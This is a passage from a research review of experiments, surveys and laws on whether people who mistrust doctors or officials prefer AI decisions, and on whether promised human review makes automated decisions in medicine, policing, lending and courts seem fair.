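The experiment's design may also have limited any effect of mistrust. The high-mistrust group scored only about 4.3 out of 7 on the mistrust scale, so it included many people with mixed feelings. In both versions of the scenario, the results came by email, so nobody met a doctor. A patient who dreads a dismissive doctor had no encounter to avoid, unlike a driver who chooses a red-light camera over a police stop.

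Lee and Rich also interviewed 21 people, most of them with medium or high mistrust, who disagreed about whether AI would be biased. Six thought AI could not be biased, and three of these said it might avoid doctors' bias against Black people. Another six brought up bias in AI as a worry before the interviewers did. All six were Black and had medium or high mistrust, and they wanted to know how accurate the AI was on darker skin. Mistrustful patients could therefore show no preference on average even if some welcome AI and others are wary of it.

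Promises of fairness did not reassure everyone. Fifteen of the 21 interviewees preferred a description of the AI that mentioned measures against discrimination. But the most mistrustful interviewee called it "lip service" and wanted more tangible commitments, such as recruiting Black people for clinical trials. The promise of fairness in one description made another interviewee consider for the first time that AI might be unfair.

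### What happens when people read about inequality?

*Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments from 2020 with 2,819 participants in the United States and Singapore. Participants imagined having severe shortness of breath during the Covid-19 pandemic and choosing between two hospitals with too little equipment. A doctor decided which patients got priority at one hospital, and an algorithm decided at the other.

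In the first experiment, some participants also read that African Americans made up 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its Covid-19 deaths, and that white doctors tend to under-diagnose African American patients. All participants then rated their preference from 1 (definitely the doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm). The third experiment repeated this procedure with new participants about a month later.

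| Experiment | Participants | Did not read about inequality | Read about inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Black | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| First | White | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Third | Black | 2.05 | 2.60 |
| Third | White | 2.00 | 2.17 |

A score of 3 means no preference between the doctor and the algorithm. In the first experiment, reading about inequality removed Black participants' average preference for the doctor but did not make them prefer the algorithm. In the third experiment, they still leaned towards the doctor.

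Black and white participants who had not read about inequality preferred the doctor about equally. This suggests that long-standing mistrust of medicine is not enough to make an algorithm attractive, because otherwise Black participants would have been keener on it than white participants. Perhaps people don't think about their mistrust when they answer such a question, or perhaps it lowers their opinion of the hospital's algorithm as much as of its doctors.

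It is unclear why the effect was smaller in the third experiment. Bigman and colleagues suggest that the protests after the killing of George Floyd may have already made people think about inequality. If so, participants who read nothing about inequality should also have become more favourable to the algorithm, but their scores barely changed.

The evidence that the text affected disadvantaged people more than others is also mixed. This difference was clear in the first experiment but not statistically significant in the third. When Bigman and colleagues pooled the first three experiments, they estimated it at 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.57.

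In the fourth experiment, 860 Americans had to choose between the hospital with the algorithm and the one with the doctor. Some first read that Black, Latino and Indigenous people were dying of Covid-19 at three times the rate of white people. Of those, 26% chose the algorithm, compared with 19% of the others. Among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, who had the most reason to worry, 33% of those who read about the death rates chose the algorithm and about two-thirds still chose the doctor. Of the others in these groups, 21% chose the algorithm.

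These results may be somewhat inflated. Bigman and colleagues excluded participants who couldn't correctly say whether the text had mentioned inequality, which could have left different kinds of people in the two groups. With everyone included, the overall effect fell just short of statistical significance in the third and fourth experiments.

### Is distrust of doctors the reason?

Bigman and colleagues' explanation is that inequality weakens doctors' authority. In the third experiment, they measured belief in that authority with questions such as whether a patient should obey a doctor's orders even if the patient disagrees. Reading about inequality lowered Black participants' belief in doctors' authority from 3.34 to 3.05 on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on white participants.

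Bigman and colleagues estimate that doctors' weaker authority accounted for only 0.06 of the 0.55 points by which Black participants moved towards the algorithm. They also tested trust in physicians as a possible explanation and found no significant result. A person can become less willing to obey doctors without considering them less trustworthy.

The experiment in Singapore also suggests that something besides distrust was involved. The participants were 416 university students, some of whom read that more than 95% of the country's Covid-19 cases were among its lowest-paid foreign workers, who lived in crowded dormitories. The text did not blame doctors, who had no control over the crowding. Yet the students' average preference for AI rose from 1.96 to 2.41, mainly because of those who considered themselves less well off. They may have wanted an impartial rule because the situation seemed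 unfair, whatever they thought of doctors.

None of the texts mentioned that algorithms can be biased. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that learning this might make people more averse to algorithms.

### A promise that the AI is unbiased

*Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a promise of impartiality attracts patients. In early 2021, the researchers asked 2,675 Americans to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and to choose between seeing a specialist and going to a clinic where AI would make the diagnosis. The sample included extra Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American respondents. After weighting to match the US population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI.

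Robertson and colleagues randomly varied what respondents read about the two options.

| Information given | Odds of choosing the AI multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The AI is more accurate than specialists | 1.48 |
| A trained counsellor at the AI clinic will listen to the patient for 45 minutes | 1.27 |
| The patient's own doctor usually recommends the AI clinic | 1.25 |
| Doctors can be racially biased, but the AI's design and testing prevent this | 1.10 |
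| The patient's own doctor will explain the results and take them into account | 0.88 |

The last two effects could easily be due to chance. The first effect multiplies the odds by 1.48, which would raise support for the AI from 45% to about 55%.

The statement about racial bias multiplied Black respondents' odds of choosing the AI by only 1.17, which could be chance. It should have appealed especially to them if they were looking to escape biased doctors. The job applicants in Koch-Bayram and colleagues' study were similarly unmoved when a company said its evaluator prevented bias.

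Bigman and colleagues' text may have had a larger effect because it described people dying and was the only thing that varied. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, the statement was one of several claims about the clinic, and respondents may have treated it as advertising.

Among respondents who trusted AI companies equally, Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to choose the AI, with odds 0.73 times as high. Black respondents were more likely to trust those companies (57% compared with 49%). Without adjusting for trust, their odds of choosing the AI were 0.84 times as high as white respondents', a difference that could be due to chance. Neither result is evidence that Black respondents preferred AI more than white respondents did.

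Trust in medicine barely predicted whether people chose the AI. Robertson and colleagues measured trust on a scale from −5 to 5. Each extra point of trust in hospitals multiplied the odds of choosing the AI by 0.95, and each extra point of trust in one's own healthcare provider multiplied them by 0.96. Both estimates fit the idea that people who distrust medicine turn to AI instead, but they are small and not statistically significant. Trust in AI companies was a much stronger predictor, with each extra point multiplying the odds by 1.29.

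However, about four in five respondents trusted their provider, including 77% of Black respondents, so relatively few had a strong reason to want an alternative. People can also mistrust medicine in general and still trust their own doctor.

### Does mistrust of the health system extend to its AI?

Many Americans see potential in medical AI but doubt that the health system will use it well. A Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 people, conducted in 2022 and published in 2023, provides a baseline from before most people had used a chatbot. Parker and colleagues report that 44% of the national sample thought greater use of AI would reduce unfair treatment based on race, and 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. But 75% were more worried that healthcare providers would adopt AI too fast than too slowly.

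Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 Americans in mid-2023 and found that 65.8% had little trust in their own healthcare system to use AI responsibly. People with high general trust in the system had 4.29 times the odds of trusting it with AI, compared with people with low general trust. For example, if 20% of the low-trust group trusted the system with AI, about 52% of the high-trust group would. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.66 times the odds of trusting the system with AI, compared with those who hadn't, even after the analysis accounted for general trust.

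This result is consistent with distrust of the health system carrying over to AI, but respondents were asked how the health system will behave, so a link was almost inevitable. They also didn't compare the AI with a doctor, so the result doesn't rule out that mistrustful patients prefer AI to doctors.

After Nong and Platt accounted for trust and discrimination, Black respondents were no less trusting than white respondents and slightly more likely to believe their health system would protect them from harmful AI. Personal experience may therefore matter more than race, as it seemed to in Koch-Bayram and colleagues' research on hiring. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026) also reports that people who had experienced discrimination in medical settings were more likely to distrust the recommendations they read about.

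Support for AI again depends on the alternatives offered. In that survey, only 18% to 21% of respondents, depending on the illness, preferred a doctor who used AI when they could instead have a doctor alone or one with a different decision aid. By contrast, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) reports that 62% of patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis, when they did not have to give up another option.

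Comparing men and women gives further reason to doubt that mistrust of doctors is enough to make people favour AI. *Correlates of Patient Trust in Doctors* (2025), a study of 8,500 Americans aged 52 or older, found that women trusted doctors less than men did, a gap over three times as large as the one between Black and white participants. If mistrust of doctors made people favour AI, women should be keener on it than men, but women in Nong and Platt's survey were less likely than men to trust the health system to use AI responsibly. This comparison is only suggestive, because women may have other reasons to be cautious about AI.

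### AI for the doctor and AI for the patient

A hospital's diagnostic software belongs to the institution the patient mistrusts, while a patient can use a chatbot at home. For *Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention*, Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,939 Americans in spring 2025 to compare AI used by doctors with AI used by patients. Respondents imagined that a blood test had shown they were at risk of type 2 diabetes. In one scenario, their doctor used AI to draft a treatment plan and then revised it. In the other, the doctor told them about a chatbot that would advise them on diet and exercise.

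Overall, 47% of respondents were comfortable with the doctor's use of AI and 39% with the chatbot. Black respondents' odds of being comfortable with the doctor's use of AI were about half those of white respondents (odds ratio 0.51). Their odds of being comfortable with the chatbot were 1.29 times those of white respondents, but this difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the difference between the two odds ratios is too large to be due to chance.

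This fits the idea that mistrust of doctors carries over to AI mainly when doctors control it. It is not evidence that Black patients prefer chatbots to doctors, because neither scenario offered a doctor without AI. The chatbot was also not fully independent, since the doctor recommended it and it had access to the patient's health records.

There is little direct evidence on whether people who feel dismissed by doctors turn to chatbots. Carmona Clavijo and colleagues asked respondents whether they felt respected when they sought healthcare. Those who felt less respected were less comfortable with both the chatbot and the doctor's AI. The link with the chatbot was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for other attitudes, such as trust in the health system. However, someone who can't get a doctor to listen may use a chatbot without feeling comfortable about it.

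Patients who turn to a chatbot may have trouble judging its advice. The review *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (2026) describes a study in which patients could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors'. They rated inaccurate AI advice about as highly as doctors' advice, and sometimes higher. A patient who feels dismissed could therefore find a chatbot more satisfying than a doctor and still get worse advice from it.

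Some people's mistrust extends to chatbots on their phones. One participant in Parker and colleagues' research thought many Black people her age would not trust a mental health app, because they would suspect that a therapist was reading their messages or that someone might lock them up.

### Wanting AI to check the doctor

Research by Parker and colleagues shows that the same person can hope AI will protect them from doctors and fear how doctors will use it. In 2024, they surveyed 18 Black adults in a southeastern US city, 16 of whom then joined group discussions. In the survey, 78% expected AI to reduce racial bias in medicine, compared with 44% in Pew's national sample. But the researchers work for Google and recruited from people who had volunteered for the company's studies, and all but one participant had already used AI. The discussions are more useful for understanding how people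 reason than for estimating how many people share their views.

Several participants wanted AI to give them a second opinion. One man thought he would have better chances with AI than with a white doctor, because a system would not naturally discriminate against him. Another liked the idea of having "something to check the doc", but he was among those who worried that AI would absorb its makers' biases.

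One woman watched a video of software that detects pain from a patient's face. Doctors often underestimate Black patients' pain, so an impartial measurement could help. But she pointed out that the software doesn't hand out the medicine: "I still have to rely on the medical staff to do their part." She said she would feel a little better if the AI also checked whether patients had received what they needed.

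In the toy model, her *c* would be high for software that only informs the staff, who could ignore it, and lower for software that checks on them. Her answer suggests that *c* can differ even between two tools in the same hospital.

Using AI to check doctors is also fairly popular with patients in general. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), 48% of respondents supported it and 20% opposed it. But 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions that involve AI, so many respondents presumably wanted AI to check their doctor but not replace them.

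### What kind of mistrust is it?

AI can appeal to mistrustful patients only if it seems to fix what they mistrust. Baseman and colleagues interviewed 16 people in subsidised housing in a city in the southern United States, nearly all of them Black and most in their sixties or seventies. Many suspected that doctors ordered tests and prescribed drugs to make money. A machine that ignores race would not address that concern, and patients may expect a hospital that puts profit first to choose its software for profit too.

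The interviewees' views of AI depended largely on the intentions of the people who built or used it. One thought AI could reduce mistrust if people built it with good intentions, but was sure that someone would misuse it. Another trusted doctors and so was happy for them to use AI. Others saw a doctor's use of AI as another reason for doubt. One of them asked why someone who had been to medical school would "need a computer to tell you something".

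Interviewees also complained that doctors rushed them. One said that doctors spend about seven minutes with a patient, and several said they trusted doctors who took the time to listen. This may help explain why Robertson and colleagues' respondents were more willing to choose the AI clinic when offered a 45-minute conversation with a counsellor, but not when promised racial impartiality. The counsellor was a person, so some patients may have been attracted to the AI clinic by the human attention that came with it.

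The experiments also left out the option of finding a different doctor, which many mistrustful patients already use. Some of Baseman and colleagues' interviewees said that being able to switch made them less worried about seeing a doctor they might not trust. One of Lee and Rich's interviewees, a Black woman with high medical mistrust, felt that she had mostly been treated fairly because most of her doctors had been Black or from other minorities. For patients like her, a doctor they trust may be a better alternative than AI.

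## Does a promise of human review make automated decisions more legitimate, and to whom?

A promise of human review tends to make an automated decision seem fairer if the reviewer examines every case and has the final say. Lighter forms of review have much less effect. It is less clear whether the promise reassures people who distrust the reviewer's institution. A judge's final say over an algorithm seems to reassure some Black Americans less than white Americans. But Americans in another experiment rated a policing algorithm as fairer when an officer checked its work, even though they rated an officer working alone as no fairer than the algorithm alone.

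Human review means that a person checks, approves or can overturn a machine's decision, either before it takes effect or on appeal. A benefits office could truthfully promise human review whether an official reassesses every claim, glances at a few, or reads only the files of people who complain.

### How many people want a human check?

In a German survey from before ChatGPT's release, 73% of respondents did not want algorithms to make decisions without a human check. A European survey from the same period asked respondents which of two statements they agreed with more. One welcomed algorithms as more objective and the same for everyone. But 64% agreed more with the other, which said that algorithms might be objective but that the respondent felt uneasy when computers made decisions about them.

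The check in the German question ruled out only machines that act alone, so people could have wanted it and still been happy to let an algorithm do most of the work. The European question did not offer an algorithm with human review as an option. Its more popular answer also included the statement that algorithms might be objective, so proof of impartiality might not persuade the people who chose it.

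People still seem to want a human in charge, at least in medicine, since most respondents to the 2026 radiology survey wanted the doctor to be responsible. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* also reports that people's concerns about automated decisions include the loss of the human element and a belief that algorithms can't capture how complex people are.

The people who would review automated decisions may want that review even more than the public does. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, describes a survey about an AI system for triage (deciding which patients to treat first). The public was more willing than medical professionals to use the system's results directly, while the professionals tended to want the results as a reference and to make the final decision themselves. But the public was also more divided, as nearly 2.5 times as many citizens as professionals thought that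 nobody should use the system.

None of these totals shows whether people who distrust doctors or officials want a human check less than other people do.

### What kind of review makes a difference?

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) asked 1,598 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the fairness of three kinds of government decision. In one, the police predicted where violent assaults would happen and decided whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons. In another, a school admissions board estimated whether applicants would graduate. In the third, an immigration officer placed refugees where they were likely to find work.

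The researchers randomly varied how much of the work an algorithm did. In two of the four versions, the algorithm made an assessment and a human had the final say. In one of these, the human always did their own analysis too. In the other, the human did so only sometimes and usually relied on the algorithm. Each participant saw the same version for all three decisions and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

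| Who decides | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and human always does own analysis | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and human sometimes does own analysis | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Thorough human review raised the algorithm's average rating by 0.56 points, putting it above the rating for a human working alone. Occasional review raised it by 0.20 points. The human could overrule the algorithm in both versions, so participants cared how thoroughly the human reviewed decisions as well as whether the human could change them.

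Participants gave these ratings without knowing how any case turned out. Someone who has just lost their benefits may be less reassured to hear that an official reviewed the file.

An experiment on bank loans in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from a more limited form of review. The researchers told 267 people about Kim, whose online loan application had been rejected. Kim wanted the money for a house in some versions and for a holiday in others. The researchers also varied whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee oversaw cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, and whether Kim could contest the result.

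The right to contest accounted for about 14% of the variation in how fair participants thought the procedure was, after setting aside the other factors. Human oversight accounted for less than 1%, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. Explanations improved ratings of the information Kim received and accounted for 22% of the variation in those ratings. Participants who rated the information higher also tended to rate overall fairness higher. These effects did not differ detectably between loans for a house and loans for a holiday.

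Ratings of overall procedural fairness also did not differ detectably between an appeal to the system and an appeal to a person, though participants may have considered the human appeal more ethical. In the first, Kim could object and send new information to the same system that had refused the loan. In the second, a different person would make a fresh decision from the original information.

By contrast, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found a large benefit from human involvement. The experiment asked 223 people about a city that used AI to detect illegal holiday lets. In some versions, the AI's assessment led directly to a warning letter, while in others a civil servant evaluated the assessment and decided whether to send the letter.

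Participants who read about the civil servant rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. They also thought the decision maker had more ability, integrity and goodwill. The civil servant's involvement accounted for 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 24% in integrity and 18% in goodwill.

The two results may differ because the humans had different roles. The bank employee supervised a system that normally decided by itself, while the civil servant made every decision. Yurrita and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a person supervised every algorithmic decision, again with no detectable benefit. People may doubt that someone who supervises a machine will step in.

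The questions in the holiday-let experiment may also have contributed by drawing participants' attention to the civil servant, because participants rated the decision maker's ability, goodwill and integrity before they rated fairness. Including the civil servant raised the city's average goodwill rating from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is still negative.

Other research suggests that mentioning a human can help even outside such detailed scenarios. The University of Tokyo's *Faculty news* announces an online experiment by Naomi Aoki on how public trust in AI depends on an assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop". AI Magazine's *AI in preventative healthcare benefits from the human touch* describes a study of 15,000 users of a South Korean health app, which found that emphasising a human expert's involvement could make people more likely to accept the AI's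 suggestions. These were real users, but they could ignore a suggestion to exercise more in a way that people can't ignore a fine.

Most of the experiments on government and banking measured fairness, which is only part of perceived legitimacy. A person can think a procedure is fair and still deny that a city has the right to search them.

### Why might a reviewer help?

One reason is that people expect two checks to be more accurate than one. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought a human alone and an algorithm alone were about equally accurate, but expected better results from thorough review, in which a human always did a separate analysis. That expectation explained a considerable part of thorough review's advantage over a human alone. It did not explain why the algorithm alone scored lowest, so participants disliked something about the algorithm besides the mistakes they expected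 it to make.

They may have disliked having nobody to talk to. Before the holiday-let experiment, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes. Six thought AI could not take account of context or let people argue their case. One said that even if owners might lie, "you still give the owner a chance to at least defend and argue", and added that the city's database might contain an old licence, which an owner could presumably clear up in a short conversation.

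Review can happen without such a conversation, though, since an official can reassess a file without speaking to the person it concerns. People felt that Kim had little voice even with a right to contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to +3, average ratings of Kim's voice were −1.84 without the right, −0.81 when Kim could object to the original decision and −0.65 when another person would make a new decision.

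#### Discretion for unusual cases

People may also want someone who can make an exception. Two experiments at a technical university in early 2020 distinguished this wish from a general preference for humans. Students worked in pairs on a tedious computer task, and the computer doubled one partner's earnings at random. Other students had proposed rules for dividing the money, such as equal shares or payment by results, and the computer had drawn one of them. The workers did not know which rule had been drawn.

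In the first experiment, 60 workers could pay 10 cents to choose whether a human or an algorithm would apply the rule. The human could switch to a different rule after seeing what each partner had earned, but the algorithm could not. Of the workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% paid for the algorithm, and 27% kept their 10 cents.

In the second experiment, with 58 workers, a human who switched rules would lose their entire €10 fee, so they were very likely to apply the original rule. Of the workers, 14% chose the human, 19% chose the algorithm and 67% did not pay for either. Workers in the first experiment apparently valued the human's freedom to depart from the rule, since most of the interest in having a human disappeared when using that freedom meant losing the fee.

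A reviewer who can only confirm the machine's decision may therefore add little to its appeal. But the workers may have expected too much from human discretion. Only 4 of the 20 humans who could switch rules for free did so, and all four switched to the rule they had proposed. They may have been enforcing their own views of fairness rather than responding to anything unusual about the pair they were judging.

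#### Someone to blame

A third possibility is that people want someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Some legal scholars fear that officials could avoid blame by saying they only followed an algorithm's advice. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) found no evidence that this works.

Researchers told Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge had decided alone. In others, the judge had received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed or rejected it. Respondents rated how much they blamed the judge.

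In two samples totaling 2,765 respondents, people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. Rejecting the algorithm increased blame by about 6% of the scale. Both effects are small, and neither was statistically significant in a later sample of 1,423 people. Blaming the algorithm as well did not lead respondents to blame the judge less.

Some evidence also suggested that people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment. This fits Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that people give little credit to an official who usually goes along with the machine.

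So a human with the final say gives people someone to blame. But this alone may not attract people much. In the second student experiment, workers could pay 10 cents to have a human to blame, and few did.

### Does distrust of the reviewer's institution weaken the promise?

These benefits all depend on who the reviewer is. Someone who thinks the police are prejudiced may expect an officer to listen without sympathy, use discretion against them and escape blame. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) note in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that groups with a history of discrimination may reasonably distrust signals of trustworthiness that most people accept. A promise that "an official will check" could be such a signal. They also point out that citizens often have to use a public service whether or not they want AI involved.

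The most direct evidence comes from experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, in which giving a judge the final say did less to close the fairness gap among Black liberals than among white and conservative participants. But race and politics are only rough measures of distrust.

Fine and colleagues' results are less consistent. Adding the judge's own expertise to the AI raised Black participants' ratings of procedural justice for bail decisions about as much as white participants'. For sentencing decisions, it lowered Black participants' ratings, though that drop could be due to chance.

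#### What the policing results suggest

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's police scenario offers indirect evidence that review can help even when people think poorly of the reviewer. Participants rated a police officer working alone 0.50 points lower than an immigration officer working alone. The researchers suggest that police abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd, may have reduced trust in officers. Participants rated the algorithm only 0.21 points lower for police searches than for refugee placement. If distrust of the police explained both differences, *c* in the toy model would be about 0.4. But some participants may instead have objected to searching everyone in an area.

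Thorough review raised the algorithm's rating by 0.52 points in policing, almost as much as in school admissions (0.59) and refugee placement (0.58). This suggests that people can be reassured by reviewers they don't respect. Participants may have thought that even an officer they didn't admire could catch an absurd prediction, or that the algorithm would restrain the officer, so each would make up for the other's weaknesses.

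This result is an average, though, so review could have done nothing for some participants. If a quarter of participants gained nothing and the rest gained 0.69 points, the average would still be about 0.52. About 26% of participants were Black, and they rated the procedures fairer overall than other participants did, partly because they expected the procedures to be more accurate. But that comparison combines all four versions, so it doesn't show whether review reassured Black participants more or less than others.

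#### Which kind of distrust?

Doubts about an official's integrity may weaken the promise more than doubts about their goodwill. In the holiday-let experiment, each extra point of perceived integrity was associated with a fairness rating 0.63 points higher, and each extra point of perceived ability with one 0.42 points higher. Perceived goodwill had no significant association with fairness once the analysis accounted for integrity and ability.

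By a rough calculation from the published figures, the civil servant's greater integrity and ability each accounted for about half of the gain in fairness. The promise might therefore be only about half as reassuring to a homeowner who thinks city officials are competent but corrupt. This is an inference from correlations, since the researchers did not vary how corrupt the officials seemed.

Ozer and colleagues tested whether trust matters, but they measured trust in experts rather than in courts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed the advice, the most trusting respondents blamed the judge about 17% less, though this difference was less certain. A reviewer who overrules a machine may therefore reassure people who distrust experts but alarm people who trust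 them.

Race did not detectably change how the advice affected blame. But in every version of the story, the judge was too lenient. People who expect prejudice from judges are more likely to worry about a judge who jails someone without good reason, and might have reacted differently to that mistake.

### Feared discretion or a wanted hearing?

Little of this evidence measures distrust of the reviewer's institution, so two explanations of how distrustful people see review are plausible, and both are inferences.

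Human review may bring back the problem that people who distrust human decision makers were trying to escape. A driver who prefers a red-light camera because it can't see race has little reason to welcome a police officer who decides which of its photographs lead to fines. There was a hint of this concern in the loan experiment. Participants thought the process was, if anything, slightly less consistent and slightly more biased when an employee oversaw it, and 39 of the 267 wrote that algorithms help to remove human bias.

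On the other view, distrustful people want a hearing as much as anyone else, perhaps more, because officials have ignored them before. In the same loan experiment, 75 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version already included some. A counsellor who would listen made Robertson and colleagues' respondents more likely to choose an AI clinic, but a promise that their own doctor would consider the AI's results did not. The doctor's role is closer than the counsellor's to what institutions usually mean by review.

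Both views can be right if people distinguish between routine review and review they request. Suppose an algorithm assesses 100 valid benefit claims and wrongly rejects 10. A claimant who trusts the officials and one who distrusts them might expect the following from a reviewer. The numbers are made up.

| Claimant's view of officials | Wrong rejections reversed | Correct approvals overturned | Net gain if officials review every claim | Net gain if they review only rejections, on request |
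|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 6 | 1 | +5 | +6 |
| Distrustful | 2 | 5 | −3 | +2 |

The distrustful claimant expects routine review to do more harm than good, but still sees some value in an appeal, because the reviewer can't take away a benefit that the algorithm has already refused. This could help explain why the right to contest had a clear effect in the loan experiment and oversight had none. This reasoning might not hold if an appeal costs money or could lead to a harsher penalty, or if the claimant thinks officials never admit mistakes.

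If people who distrust an institution mainly fear human discretion, they should prefer the option to appeal over routine review, and an outside reviewer should reassure them more than one who works there. If they mainly want a hearing, a reviewer who talks to them should help more than one who only reads the file, even if both work for the institution.

Testing this would take a large experiment. Even if half of the participants distrust the institution, the difference between how trusting and distrustful people react to a promise of review has twice the standard error of the average reaction. Detecting a difference as large as the average reaction would therefore take about four times as many people as detecting the average itself, and detecting a difference half that size would take about sixteen times as many. An experiment with 200 or 300 people, like the loan and holiday-let experiments,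 could miss a promise's failure to reassure most distrustful people.

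## Do human reviewers correct the machine, and what other safeguards are available?

Human reviewers correct some of a machine's mistakes and add others of their own. In the one randomised field trial with judges, the judges made fewer errors than the risk score would have made alone. Elsewhere, many judges did worse when they overruled a score, and Black defendants got longer sentences when judges departed from one. Reviewers in hiring and lending failed to stop an AI from discriminating. Even so, the law in Europe and parts of the United States relies heavily on human review, including for people who distrust the reviewers.

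### What the law asks of reviewers

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

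A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the machine recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The GDPR doesn't cover police work or criminal prosecutions, where a separate EU directive sets similar limits.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also objects to it. National governments seem to have been wary too. An April compromise kept the ban with limited exceptions and clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it (Council of the EU, *Omnibus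 VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament had yet to agree its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the original Article 22 still applies.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit and law enforcement, so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Two people must normally confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 14 doesn't entitle the person affected to a review.

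These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The new date for the uses discussed here is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

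A new Colorado law will let people who get an adverse decision that a machine materially influenced request "meaningful human review". The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the reviewer must have training and authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence, know the system's limitations and not simply default to its output.

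That definition is demanding, but the right applies only as far as review is "commercially reasonable". EPIC, an American privacy group, adds that the law exempts many industries and that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complains on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado has published no estimate of what its draft rules would cost businesses.

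California's rules take effect on the same day, but they cover only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business can therefore avoid the rules by employing such a reviewer, whereas Colorado's rules can cover a machine that only assists a human. Both states' rules apply to areas such as lending, hiring and healthcare, and Colorado's also apply to public benefits, but neither state lists policing or criminal courts.

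Politicians sometimes mean something much broader by human control. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. A country could prevent that and still let a machine decide parking appeals by itself. Britain had loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025, though it kept a right to human intervention.

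### What judges do with a risk score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the evidence on judges who receive risk scores. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of an American pretrial score in 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they predicted reoffending no better than judges who did not see it, for both sexes and across racial groups. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could easily miss an improvement of 3 or 4 percentage points.

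A law on human review depends on whether judges who see a score decide better than the score alone would, which that comparison didn't test. An analysis of the same trial found that the score alone would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. So the judges did correct this machine, although they would have decided about as well without seeing its score.

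Overrides have been less helpful in other places. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. An earlier version of their paper estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while 10% did better. The better judges were less likely to release people whose charges involved violence or aggravating circumstances. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

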